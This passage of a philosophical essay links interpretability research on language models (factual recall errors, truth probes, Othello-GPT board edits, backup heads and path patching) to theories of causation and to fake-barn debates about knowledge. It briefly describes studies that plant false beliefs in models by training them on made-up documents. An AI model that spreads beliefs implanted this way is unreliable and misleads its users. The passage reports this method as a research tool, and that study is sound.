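They gave LLaMA-3-8B 12,293 factual sentences to complete, and it got 3,506 right. They divided the errors by how much each relied on the subject of the sentence. A model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because it has often seen the two names together, but it may complete the same sentence about an obscure person with "Portland" without any such association. They blocked attention from the subject's name and measured how far the probabilities of the next word shifted. They called an error associated if the shift was larger than the average for correct answers. There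 were 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

Then they disrupted the model's states layer by layer. The states that mattered for correct answers also mattered for associated errors. The sorting method partly guarantees this result, since it selects errors that rely on the subject. However, disrupting the states at the subject's name and at the last word gave the same pattern without blocking any attention. They also trained detectors to tell errors from correct answers using the model's internal states. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.91 to 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.58 to 0.69 on associated ones. A patching test on "Chicago" could therefore succeed equally well whether the sentence is about Obama's birth or his studies, although the answer is true only for his studies.

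Other results are more supportive of the idea of an internal mark of truth. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a classifier that reads internal states ranked a true statement above a false one 92% of the time in Llama 3.3 70B and 99% of the time in Qwen 3 8B. The paper warns that such classifiers may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show one way this separation between true and false could arise. They trained a one-layer network on text in which true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. The network first memorized individual facts, and much later its states began to separate true from false, because this helped it predict what came next. If real models learn the separation in the same way, it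 reflects which statements appear together in the training text, and it would mark "Canberra" as true in both the almanac model and the guesser's model.

### Training on altered facts

Testing directly what a stored state depends on requires changing what the model learns. One method is to train a model further on made-up documents written as though a false claim were true. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, made 25 models this way, each from 10,000 documents about a single claim. They then translated the models' mid-layer states into words and measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" came up. In the original model, these words came up far more for false claims than when there was no claim. In the retrained models, they still came up for other false claims, but not for the claim in the training documents. Slocum and colleagues,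 in *Believe It or Not* (2025), found that models trained this way rated the made-up documents on their topic as more realistic than the original model did.

These experiments are good tests of how text affects a model's state. Here too, text can affect the state without a fact behind the text, so the state depends on the fact only if the text does.

But ordinary training text comes from many writers, and truth might have an advantage because correct statements agree with one another while careless errors vary. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov added up the probability a model gave to the correct solution and all the possible wrong ones, then measured the correct solution's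 share of that total. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59%, while smaller models showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one false rule, no model in the main experiments preferred the correct solution at any size. The shares ran from 43.5% to 48.8%, and they were below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter. So training can filter out some scattered mistakes, but it may absorb a mistake that everyone makes in the same way. (The truths of arithmetic couldn't have been otherwise, so this experiment bears on dependence only indirectly. If Melbourne were the capital, most pages would presumably agree on that too.)

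### Facts that arrive in the prompt

Testing whether a fact makes a difference to the answer is easier when the fact is in the prompt. The best-studied case is a model that plays Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move flips every opposing disc that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random legal games written as lists of moves. The model never received a picture of the board or a statement of the rules. After training, its top-ranked next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. When the researchers left one of the four possible opening moves out of the training data and tested the model on unseen games, the figure was still only 0.02%, so the model hadn't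 simply memorized the games.

Given the rules, the moves determine the board. A researcher can therefore change the fact by typing in a different game and see whether the model's predictions fit the new board. She can observe that the answer depends on the fact, rather than infer it from two separate premises. Intervening on the model's internal state also shows that this dependence runs through something inside the model that represents the board.

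Li and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from the model's internal states whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the classifiers were wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with roughly 26% when they were trained on an untrained network. For each of 2,000 test cases, the researchers then took an unfinished game, chose one square, and adjusted the internal states until the classifier's output for that square changed to a different disc. If the edited board allowed eight legal moves, for example, they took the model's eight most probable moves and counted both missing legal moves and included illegal moves as errors.

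Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, repeated the experiment with a much simpler edit. They found that the model represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. To change a square, they only had to add a fixed list of numbers to the state at each layer.

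| Experiment | Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Changes a square, giving a board that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | Changes a square, giving a board that legal play cannot reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Flips a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Removes a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |

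In a more recent replication, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, got errors close to zero on 1,000 new cases, even when they edited several squares at once. They tried a range of strengths for each edit on each test case, which may have helped lower the errors.

The boards that legal play can reach are the important ones for the question of dependence. Some list of moves would have led to each of them, so the edit is at least an attempt to produce a state that the model could have been in if the fact had been different. Success on unreachable boards shows how flexibly the later layers use the state, but no legal game could have led to those boards.

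Reading a state and changing it provide different kinds of evidence, and an experimenter needs both. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a model that counts shapes in an image. A classifier could read the count from the last layers' states at the shapes' positions with over 90% accuracy, but patching those states did not change the answer. In the middle layers, patching them changed the answer, although the classifier could barely read the count. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, show that seven language models learn similar layouts of the Othello board, but they compared states without changing any, so their result supports only the step from fact to state.

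### What the Othello answers depend on

The Othello results leave some doubt about which fact makes the difference, because two different boards can allow the same moves. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) reports that an Othello model trained further to output the whole board often recovers only as much of it as it needs to work out the legal moves. The interventions couldn't have revealed this, because the researchers chose edits that changed which moves were legal.

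The state for the board is not a bottleneck either. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game onwards, the model sometimes computes the right moves at an earlier layer than the one where its states represent the right board. The model may use a shortcut for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal moves. Editing the board state still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the model seems to have more than one route from the moves played to the answer.

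Another limit, which no experiment on the model could remove, is that the model's answer depends on the board only to the extent that the board follows from the moves. Suppose two people play on a real board while a third types their moves into the model, and someone's sleeve turns over a disc. The board has changed but the list of moves has not, so the model's answer stays the same.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a similar result for position in a model trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. The model's prompt lists the start, the destination and the turns so far. They edited the model's state so that the encoded position was right next to the destination, then checked whether the model's next turn would lead there. It did on at least one ride for 99.3% of the intersections they could test, though requiring only one successful ride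 per intersection is a lenient standard.

They also found that the state for a wrong intersection sometimes becomes the strongest. Even then, the model's next turn is usually legal, because intersections with the same legal turns have similar states. It is hard to say whether a legal turn based on the wrong taxi location is luck, since the similarity between the states is systematic.

### Changing the rules

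The moves determine the board only together with the rules, and the rules are not in the prompt. Like the capital of Australia, they reach the model through training. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained the same type of model on variants of the game. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a trapped line. Many lists of moves are legal under both sets of rules but lead to different boards.

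The researchers changed the fact, generated 20 million new games from it, and trained a new model on them, which nobody can do for Canberra. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect match with the rules, the new model scored 0.988 on the changed game, and the model of ordinary Othello scored 0.995 on the ordinary one. They also repeated the board edits in models trained on two games at once, and edits developed for one game were nearly as effective in the other.

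In a model trained on both ordinary Othello and the variant, they also found a small group of parts that selects the rules. They tested it on openings that fit either game, measuring the probability the model gave to moves that are legal in only one of them. Ordinary Othello's share of that probability was initially 0.48. Pushing the group towards the variant lowered the share to 0.01, and pushing it towards ordinary Othello raised it to 0.68. These edits alone don't show where the rules came from, just as a patch doesn't show anything about Australia. The retraining does show where they came from, which was possible because the researchers had written both the rules and the program that turned them into training text.

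## Whether passing a test shows that a connected process produced the answer

Even for the last link, from internal state to answer, a patching test checks for dependence. But a state can produce an answer that doesn't depend on it, just as Suzy's throw shattered a bottle that would have shattered anyway. Whether patching can also reveal production depends on what would count as production inside a network.

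### Looking for a conserved quantity

Salmon and Dowe explained production as the transfer of conserved quantities such as momentum. Mueller asks whether anything in a neural network could serve as such a quantity. Some older networks read a text one word at a time and carry a list of numbers forward from each word to the next. Mueller suggests that the quantity in these networks might be related to that list, in which case the causes would be the parts that write to it or erase from it. Mueller leaves the question open for transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models.

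One candidate for a conserved quantity is a part's contribution to a word's score, or logit. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Hydra Effect* that the logit is the sum of the layers' contributions if a final rescaling step is held fixed. But these contributions are not conserved, because a later layer can add the same amount with the opposite sign. McGrath and colleagues found late layers that regularly cancel part of what earlier layers added.

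Mueller still recommends counterfactual methods. Many rival theories of causation exist because it is often hard to find out what would have happened otherwise, but in a network this is easy. Mueller also thinks that theories on which causes are just regularly followed by their effects can't distinguish causation from correlation, and that theories based on the shortest description of an effect may pick out variables that describe it without causing it.

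These are good reasons to keep using patching, but they concern which relation is easier to test. They don't show that dependence is the only causal relation inside a network.

### Restoring a state to find a simpler duplicate

Hall's definition of production doesn't need a conserved quantity. The network's weights and rules of calculation can serve as the laws, its layers as the moments in time, and its active parts as the events. A patched run can then supply the uncomplicated case that Hall uses as a blueprint.

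In the constructed network, a backup (B) copies the city's name only if recall (R) fails. Restoring R on the unrelated prompt gives "Canberra" while B stays at 0. Nothing else is active, so recall produces this answer. The same sequence occurs in the conference run, with R at 1, B at 0 and a score of 2, so recall produced the answer there too.

Restoring the name in the prompt (C) has the same effect on the score, but only by turning B on. B was off in the conference run, so this patch starts a different process and shows nothing about what produced the original answer. To tell the two patches apart, the researcher must check whether the states between the patched part and the answer match those in the original run.

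In a real model, the match is never perfect. Before a model turns its final list of numbers into logits, it divides the list by a measure of its overall size. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show what happens when a researcher removes a head in the last attention layer of a model where only this step comes afterwards. If S is the size of the list before the removal and S′ the size after it, then

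*change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's contribution*

If the removal shrinks the list by 2%, S/S′ is about 1.02, and the first term raises a logit of 15 by 0.3, although no other part has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda studied self-repair, in which later parts of a model make up for one that a researcher has removed. They say this rescaling alone may account for 30% of it.

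As with the two rocks, a near match has to be enough. A slight rescaling shouldn't spoil the match, because the same parts still do the same work in nearly the same proportions. A backup turning on should spoil it, but nobody has defined an exact boundary between these two kinds of change in networks.

### Production without dependence: backups in real models

McGrath and colleagues looked for backups in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, while it completed 1,209 factual prompts. They removed one attention layer at a time by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts. In their examples, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the answer, while most other attention layers hardly changed. The late layers that normally cancel part of the leading answer's score also cancelled less of it. When the removed layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses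 together restored about 70% of the lost score.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a more complete recovery in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary and John. Three heads, called name movers, do much of the copying of "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed all three, the average margin between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Meanwhile, the combined direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. A researcher who looked only at the margin would conclude that the name movers hardly mattered.

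A researcher can't correct for self-repair by adding a fixed amount to the measured effect. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from models of several families on ordinary text. They found that the rest of the model usually made up for only part of the loss, and that the amount varied widely from one word to the next. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, and the model predicted the next word better without the head.

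Mueller classifies these backups as cases of preemption. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which no backup switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly more than half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved these neurons' values in steps towards those for a statement with the opposite verdict. A backup triggered by failure should stay inactive at first and then switch on, but the later units responded roughly in proportion to the change. Of the 81 units that the neurons could affect, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of these moved against the signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that these units were already opposing the signal in the original run, and that removing the signal merely releases the opposition.

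They tested only this true-or-false task and the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the same pattern. Another result also suggests a gradual response. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes removing ten heads one at a time from Pythia-410M. The backup response grew along the way, and the suppression of copied words faded until it had almost gone. (*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) calls the removed heads retrieval heads.)

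If this is right, many real backups are already active before they are needed, unlike B in the constructed network, which is completely off until recall fails. They are like someone who is helping to push a car and pushes harder when a friend stops. Both people move the car, so the question of which one produced the motion may have no single answer. But removing either one still makes that person's contribution look smaller than it was.

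Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown strict overdetermination in a large language model, because when several parts favour the same answer their contributions to the score usually add up. But an answer can easily be overdetermined even when its score is not. Suppose a network has no backup and its score for "Canberra" is 4R + 4C − 2. With both R and C at 1, the score is 6. Removing either part lowers the score to 2, which is still enough for the network to answer "Canberra", so the answer does not depend on either part alone.

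### Dependence without production: switching off a suppressor

Now consider a network in which S suppresses English place names and P, which detects that the prompt is in English, keeps S off:

*S = 1 − P*

*m = 4R − 6S − 2*

On an English prompt that triggers recall, R and P are both 1, so S is 0, the score m is 2, and the network answers "Canberra". If a researcher sets P to 0, S rises to 1 and the score falls to −4, so the network answers something else. Setting R to 0 instead lowers the score to −2. Removing P therefore lowers the score more than removing R does, although P carries no information about the city.

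This is double prevention, with P in the role of Billy shooting down Enemy. On Hall's definition, R produces the answer and P does not, because P only keeps S off, and Hall doesn't count staying off as an event.

But the verdict depends on which numbers we treat as "off". Let T be 1 − S. The equations become

*T = P*

*m = 4R + 6T − 8*

and every setting of R and P gives the same score as before. Now P turns T on, T adds 6 to the score, and P looks like a producer. Hall already allows that production can vary with the level of description. In a network it can also vary with where one puts zero. Some units do have a natural resting value, because they output exactly zero unless something activates them. An attention head has no such value, so a claim that one head produced an answer while another merely removed an obstacle needs some justification for the chosen baseline.

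Real models contain suppressors like S. *Copy Suppression* (2023) studies two heads in GPT-2 small that suppress a name that earlier heads, called name movers, have promoted. When the researchers replaced the input from the name movers with input from unrelated prompts, the two heads paid almost equal attention to both names, with a difference of 0.08 for one head and 0.0006 for the other. The name movers therefore cause the suppression of the name they promote. In the constructed network, this would mean that R turns S on, but double prevention requires a separate part, P, that turns S off. The opposing units that Ahmad and colleagues found also respond to the part that carries the answer, so they match S but not P.

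A closer match for P may be a group of heads in the Mary and John circuit that keep the name movers from attending to "John", the name that occurs twice. They make the model more likely to answer "Mary" by reducing the competition from "John". Even this isn't pure double prevention, though, because a head's attention adds up to a fixed total, so attention withdrawn from "John" can go to "Mary".

An interchange intervention can distinguish a part like P from the recalled city. If we replace P with its value from an English prompt about France, nothing changes, because P is 1 in both runs. Replacing the recalled city in the same way changes the answer to "Paris". Passing this test is better evidence than a drop in the score, because it shows that the state helps select which city the model names.

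Passing the interchange test still doesn't prove production. In a hypothetical network, every city's name starts with a score of 2 and has its own suppressor, which subtracts 6. A state turns off the suppressor for one city. If that city is Canberra, "Canberra" stays at 2 and every other city drops to −4. Swapping in the state for France leaves "Paris" at 2 and "Canberra" at −4, which is the result required to pass the test. Yet the state selects the answer entirely by double prevention.

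### Patching a single path

Path patching lets the change travel along only one chosen route, unlike an ordinary patch, and parts off that route keep their values from the original run. The simplest case measures what McGrath and colleagues call the direct effect. They change one part, hold everything between it and the output at its original value, and measure the change in the score. The total effect also includes how all the later parts respond to the change.

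In the network with the backup, removing recall has a total effect of 0 on the conference prompt but a direct effect of −4. In the network with the suppressor, removing P has a total effect of −6 but a direct effect of 0. All of P's influence runs through S, which was off in the original run. P still mattered, because it kept S off.

Path patching works well if the investigator knows which routes to choose. The number of routes between two parts grows exponentially with the number of layers between them, and the obvious route may be the wrong one. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* describes experiments on Pythia-410M in which removing the retrieval heads completely made selected backup heads contribute more. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to those backups left the backups' contribution about the same or slightly lower. The removal must therefore affect the backups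 at least partly through other routes.

### Actual causes

Halpern and Pearl's definition of an actual cause also holds some parts at their original values, but it doesn't require the researcher to choose a route beforehand. In its latest version, a part's having a certain value is an actual cause of an answer if three conditions hold:

1. The part has that value and the model gives that answer.
2. There is some set of other parts, possibly empty, such that changing the first part while holding these at their actual values changes the answer.
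3. If the cause is a group of parts, no smaller group within it would meet the second condition.

On the conference prompt, recall meets these conditions and copying doesn't, so the definition agrees with Hall about the network with the backup. They disagree about the suppressor:

| Network | Part removed | Score before and after | Actual cause? | Producer, on Hall's definition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
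| With backup | R | 2, 2 | Yes, holding B at 0 | Yes |
| With backup | C | 2, 2 | No | No |
| With suppressor | R | 2, −2 | Yes | Yes |
| With suppressor | P | 2, −4 | Yes | No (if S = 0 counts as off) |

The definition counts P as a cause because the answer depends on P even when nothing is held fixed. So although the definition solves the problem of preemption, it is still a kind of difference-making and doesn't exclude double prevention.

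In a real model, a researcher would first have to find the backups. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from a part that does nothing. Their method removes the main parts first, then finds the parts whose removal now matters more than before. It ranked a known backup head above another head about 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

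They also held the backups at their original values after removing the three name movers, which is close to what Halpern and Pearl require. Holding the eight known backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, and holding the eight heads their own method picked lowered it by 0.90. These reductions from 2.29 leave average margins of about 1.7 and 1.4, so the model would still tend to favour "Mary". The experiment shows that the name movers were a cause of the size of the margin. To show that they caused the answer, a researcher would have to hold further parts fixed or find prompts on which the answer changes.

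Searching every combination quickly becomes impossible. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* presents an algorithm that avoids checking them one by one. Without deciding whether some variables are held or free to respond, it calculates the highest and lowest outputs the network could give. If no output in that range would change the prediction, the algorithm discards all those combinations at once. If every output in the range would change the prediction, the algorithm has found a cause. Otherwise, it settles one more variable and repeats the calculation.

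In one example, a network estimates a loan applicant's risk of default at 0.66, above the bank's limit of 0.5. Removing the applicant's high expenses lowers the estimate to 0.41, so the high expenses are a cause. Removing the negative cash flow doesn't lower it below the limit, because for this applicant the change would also introduce unsecured exposure. If we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, the estimate does fall below the limit, so negative cash flow is also a cause, though an ordinary removal test would miss it.

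The algorithm found every minimal cause within three minutes in each test case with up to 28 variables. It ran out of time in a third of the cases with 30 variables and in all cases with 34 or more. With 28 variables, there are up to 2.3 × 10¹³ ways to choose a candidate cause and a set of variables to hold fixed. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, there would be about 5 × 10⁶⁸, even if each head could only be on or off.

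The variables in these experiments were also features of the input, such as an applicant's income, rather than states inside the network. Each was either true or false, and the researchers had to supply a causal model of how the variables affect one another. Extending the method to a language model's internal states would mean handling continuous values and far more variables. The researchers say the exact search doesn't carry over directly to continuous variables, because someone would first have to specify which changes to allow and what counts as a minimal cause.

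### Tracing the original run

Walkingshaw and Erwig (2011), in *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation*, wrote a program that works out causes from diagrams like Hall's. In one diagram, a general and a major both order a private to charge, and the program identifies either order as a sufficient cause. In a second, the general's order stops the major's from taking effect, and the program identifies only the general's order as a cause. The private charges in exactly the same circumstances in both diagrams, so, as with the two rocks, finding the cause requires checking what happened in between, here whether the major's order took effect.

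A researcher studying a network can look for the process that produced the answer, because she can record every number in the original run. On the conference prompt, she would start by checking which earlier tokens the heads that add "Canberra" at the last position drew on. If they took the name from the sentence about the conference, and the layers had added nothing about a capital at the word "Australia", copying probably produced the answer. If they took it from "Australia", where an earlier layer had added the capital, recall probably did.

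Because a recorded state can contain information that nothing later uses, she would also patch each step of the apparent route, holding the rest of the network at its original values, to check that each state affects the next. Then she would restore the first state in a run without the rival source and check that the same intermediate states reappear. If both checks succeeded, she would have good evidence of a connected process from recall to answer, at the level of description she had chosen. An unchanged answer after an ordinary removal wouldn't count against such a process, because a backup might have produced the answer, and a changed answer wouldn't establish one, because the removed part might only have been keeping a suppressor off.

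## Whether ruling out luck requires the belief to depend on the fact

Goldman gave up his causal theory because of a case in which someone sees a real barn surrounded by fake ones. The fact that it is a barn causes the belief through ordinary perception, yet the believer still seems lucky to be right. Many philosophers concluded that the test for knowledge should be what the person would have believed if things had been different, which is much closer to dependence than to production.

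### A real barn among fakes

In an example from Goldman, Henry is driving through the countryside with his son. He points to a building and says, "That's a barn," and he is right. He has excellent eyesight and enough time to look. But the district is full of papier-mâché barn fronts that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry doesn't know this and hasn't seen any of them yet. Goldman expected people to say at first that Henry knows the building is a barn, and then to take it back when they hear about the fakes.

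The fakes don't affect how the barn causes Henry's belief. Light from the same building reaches the same eyes with or without them, so on a theory based only on this process, Henry knows in both cases or in neither. But with fakes nearby, one might easily have stood there instead of the barn. Goldman proposed that a person knows something by perception only if there is no relevant situation in which it is false but everything looks the same to that person. A fake barn could stand on that spot in any district, but having fakes nearby makes that possibility relevant.

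Another of Goldman's examples shows why the words "looks the same" are needed. Oscar sees a dachshund in a field and believes that it is a dog. Wolves also visit this field, and Oscar tends to mistake wolves for dogs. If a wolf had been there instead, he would still have believed he was looking at a dog. It would be absurd to conclude that he can't tell that a dachshund is a dog. Goldman's explanation is that the wolf would have led Oscar to the same belief through a quite different appearance.

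Goldman left open which possibilities are relevant. He asked whether it would matter if the only fake barns were in Sweden, or if a single one had once existed there. He was attracted to the view that the meaning of the word "know" doesn't settle such questions.

### Sensitivity and safety

Fred Dretske and Robert Nozick developed the condition now known as sensitivity. In a version that Becker (2025), in *Dretskean Sensitivity and Higher-Level Knowledge*, takes from Nozick, it reads:

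*S knows that p only if, were p false, S would not believe that p by the method S actually used.*

To test whether a belief that p is sensitive, we consider the situations most like the actual one in which p is false. Nozick added the clause about the method because of a case in which a grandmother sees that her visiting grandson is well. If he were ill, the family would keep him at home and tell her he was fine, so she would believe he was well either way. She still knows that he is well, because she can see him. The clause gives the right result, since she would not have believed it *by looking at him* if he had been ill. It also makes sensitivity weaker than dependence, because her belief is sensitive to his health but does not depend on it.

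Ernest Sosa and Duncan Pritchard are the best-known defenders of a rival condition, safety:

*S knows that p only if S could not easily have been wrong when forming the belief by the method S actually used.*

"Easily" means in situations close to the actual one. Sensitivity ("if it were false, I wouldn't believe it") and safety ("if I believed it, it would be true") are different conditions, because conditionals of this kind can't simply be reversed. Suppose a woman believes that her lottery ticket will lose because the odds against it are enormous. If it were going to win, the odds would be the same and she would still believe that it would lose, so her belief is not sensitive. *Knowledge as Fact-Tracking True Belief* counts such a belief as safe, but most people would say that she doesn't *know* she will lose, and the paper uses this to argue for sensitivity. A defender of safety could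 reply that she could easily have been wrong, since her ticket would have won if a few balls had fallen differently.

A belief can also be safe without depending on the fact. Topey points out in *Saving Sensitivity* that if p is true in every nearby situation and S believes it in all of them, the belief is safe whether or not S is responding to anything. For example, suppose a hypnotist makes a man believe that the Sun is larger than the Moon. The Sun could not easily have been smaller than the Moon, so this belief could not easily have been false. It is therefore safe on a narrow reading of safety, which considers only that belief. One can avoid this result by reading safety broadly, so that it covers every belief the man might easily have acquired in the same way. His belief is then unsafe if the hypnotist could just as easily have picked a falsehood.

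On the broad reading, Henry's belief about the barn is unsafe, since he could easily have pointed at the next building along. Whether it is sensitive depends on what would have been in the field if the barn had not been there, which the story leaves out. If the field had been empty, Henry wouldn't have believed that he saw a barn, but if it had contained a fake, he would have.

Saul Kripke turned this detail into an objection. In Topey's version, all the real barns in the district are red and all the fakes are green, and someone would have put up a green fake if the real barn had not been there. The belief "there's a barn" is therefore insensitive, but "there's a *red* barn" is sensitive, since nobody would have mistaken a green fake for a red barn. So a person could fail to know that there is a barn in the field yet meet the condition for knowing that there is a red one. Topey concludes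 that sensitivity is an imperfect proxy for responding to the facts, and that a sensitive belief can still be true only by accident.

### How many people deny that Henry knows

The barn case persuades only those who agree that Henry doesn't know. In *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues (2014) told a similar story to 234 people in streets and parks in New Jersey and New York. A tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a farming area, and the townspeople have put up fake house fronts to keep tourists coming. A driver called Gerald points out a cow and then one of the surviving houses. Participants rated whether he knew what he had seen, from 0 ("Doesn't Know") to 6 ("Knows").

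Among the 169 people who passed the comprehension questions, those asked about the cow averaged 5.05, and those asked about the house averaged 4.11. When the story added that Gerald had already passed many false fronts, the averages were 5.19 and 4.51. So the fakes made people somewhat less willing to say that he knew, but most still leaned towards saying so. People over 30 were more doubtful about the house (3.64) than younger people (4.89).

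The difference between age groups did not reappear in a larger survey. In *Further Insights on Fake-Barn Cases and Intuition Variation*, Bergenholtz, Busch and Praëm (2021) used the same story with American participants recruited online. Of the 348 who passed the comprehension questions, 65.8% said that Gerald knew he had seen a house, and the figure was the same above and below the median age. However, many participants may have used "know" loosely to mean that Gerald felt sure. Of those asked, 29.3% said he knew that he had seen more than one real house, although the story mentions only one.

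Philosophers also disagree about whether Henry, the man in Goldman's story, knows. William Lycan, for one, has defended a view on which he does. The barn case is therefore weak evidence that knowledge requires the belief to depend on the fact. It is better evidence that if Henry doesn't know, a causal connection between fact and belief isn't enough for knowledge.

### Ice, an implant and a clock

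The main argument against requiring dependence comes from cases in which a belief lacks it and still seems to be knowledge.

Comesaña and Sartorio (2014), in *Difference-Making in Epistemology*, adapt a case from Jonathan Vogel. A man leaves a glass of ice outside at noon on a July day in Tucson, Arizona. Two hours later, far away, he concludes that the ice has melted. If it had not melted, the reason would have to be something freakish, such as a sudden frost or a prankster with a chemical that stops ice from thawing. He wouldn't have heard about it, so he would still have believed, on the same grounds, that the ice had melted. His belief is therefore not sensitive. It still seems to be knowledge, and it is safe, because nothing of the kind happened or was at all likely to happen. If we deny that he knows, we must probably also deny that anyone knows much about things they are not currently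 observing.

Another proposal is that the man's belief must depend on his grounds rather than on the melting itself. His grounds are that he left the ice outside in hot weather, so this version requires that if he hadn't left it outside, he would not have believed on those grounds that it had melted. But suppose a neuroscientist has put a device in his brain that would have made him believe he had left the ice outside even if he hadn't. In fact he did leave it outside and remembers doing so, and the device never acts. The required dependence fails, because if he hadn't left the ice outside, he would still have had the same belief on the same supposed grounds. Yet he seems to know that the ice has melted, since everything that actually happens in his head also happens in the head of someone without an implant. This is another case of preemption, with memory as the cause and the device as the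 backup. Whether his belief is safe depends on how easily he might have left the ice indoors.

In *Knowledge is Believing Something Because It's True*, Bogardus and Perrin (2020) offer a case, the Atomic Clock, in which they think sensitivity and safety both fail. The world's most accurate clock hangs in Smith's office. It keeps time with a delicate radiation sensor, and this morning, against all odds, someone left a little radioactive material nearby. The material could decay at any moment, which would disrupt the sensor and freeze the clock on "8:22", but it has not decayed yet. Smith walks in at 8:22, looks at the clock, which is running perfectly, and believes that it is 8:22.

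Her belief is unsafe, because she could easily have looked a minute later, found the clock frozen and got the time wrong. It is also insensitive, because if it had not been 8:22 when she looked, it would have been slightly earlier or later, and the clock might well have frozen by then, leaving her still believing that it was 8:22. Bogardus and Perrin find it obvious that she knows the time anyway, because the danger never affected the clock. They also explain how to construct more such cases, by taking the best method of forming beliefs you can think of and putting it in danger of a breakdown that doesn't happen.

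Russell's man reads the right time off a stopped clock. If Smith's clock had also been stopped when she looked, either of them would have been wrong at a slightly different moment. So if Smith knows the time and he doesn't, it must be because her clock was actually working. But the Atomic Clock case also resembles the barn case, since Smith and Henry both use a method that is working properly at the time but could easily have led to error. Anyone who says Henry lacks knowledge because he could easily have been wrong has to say the same about Smith or find a relevant difference between them.

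### Narrower methods and normal conditions

One way to defend both conditions is to describe the believer's method more narrowly. Remembering where one put a glass is a different method from having a device supply the answer, so if the implant had supplied the man's belief, he would not have held it by the method he actually used. Likewise, if Smith's method is reading a *working* clock, situations in which the clock has frozen no longer count against her.

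It is unclear which facts a method can include. If it can include the fact that the clock is working, it is hard to see why it can't include the fact that a stopped clock happens to be right. The method "reading a clock that stopped at 8:22, at 8:22" never leads to error, so Russell's man would pass too. Becker cites several critics who argue that every way of distinguishing methods has bad consequences somewhere.

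A narrower method doesn't obviously help with the ice, because the man would reason the same way on the day of a freak frost. Kevin Wallbridge defends sensitivity in such cases partly by allowing reasoning backwards from effect to cause. On such a reading, one might say that if the ice had not melted, it would have been because the man had never put it outside, and then he would not have believed it had melted. Hall's account of dependence forbids this step, because allowing it would also make a storm depend on a barometer. According to Becker, Guido Melchior objects that the approach gives very uneven results, allowing some pieces of inductive knowledge and excluding others that seem no worse.

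Bob Beddor and Carlotta Pavese defend safety differently. As Bogardus and Perrin report their view, a belief is knowledge if and only if the same way of believing would succeed in every relevant situation where conditions are at least as normal as they actually are. Normal conditions are roughly those we would think fair for the task. A clock frozen by radiation would put Smith at an unfair disadvantage, so the situations in which it freezes don't count, and her belief is safe.

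Bogardus and Perrin reply with a dilemma. If knowledge requires success in *every* situation at least as normal as the actual one, hardly anyone knows anything by a fallible method. But a good student knows many of the answers on a fair exam, even though she sometimes gets one wrong in perfectly normal conditions. If knowledge requires success only in *many* such situations, the condition is too weak. Suppose someone unexpectedly gives you eye drops that blur your vision and makes you read an eye chart, and you guess a letter correctly. In most situations at least as normal as this one, you have had no eye drops and read the chart easily, so your guess would count as knowledge.

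The exam example is less decisive than it looks, because a defender could say that the student uses one method when she works out an answer properly and another when she slips. That brings back the problem of describing methods. The barn case also raises a problem for this reply. If a frozen clock is a less normal thing to read than a clock in danger of freezing, then a fake barn is arguably a less normal thing to look at than a real barn with fakes nearby. We should then ignore the situations in which Henry looks at a fake, and conclude that he knows he sees a barn. That may be the right answer, but it removes one of the main reasons for wanting a safety condition.

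### Sensitive reasons

Becker's own defence of sensitivity goes back to Dretske, who in 1971 asked about a person's reasons rather than their beliefs. If someone knows that p on the basis of a reason R, then

*R would not be the case unless p were the case.*

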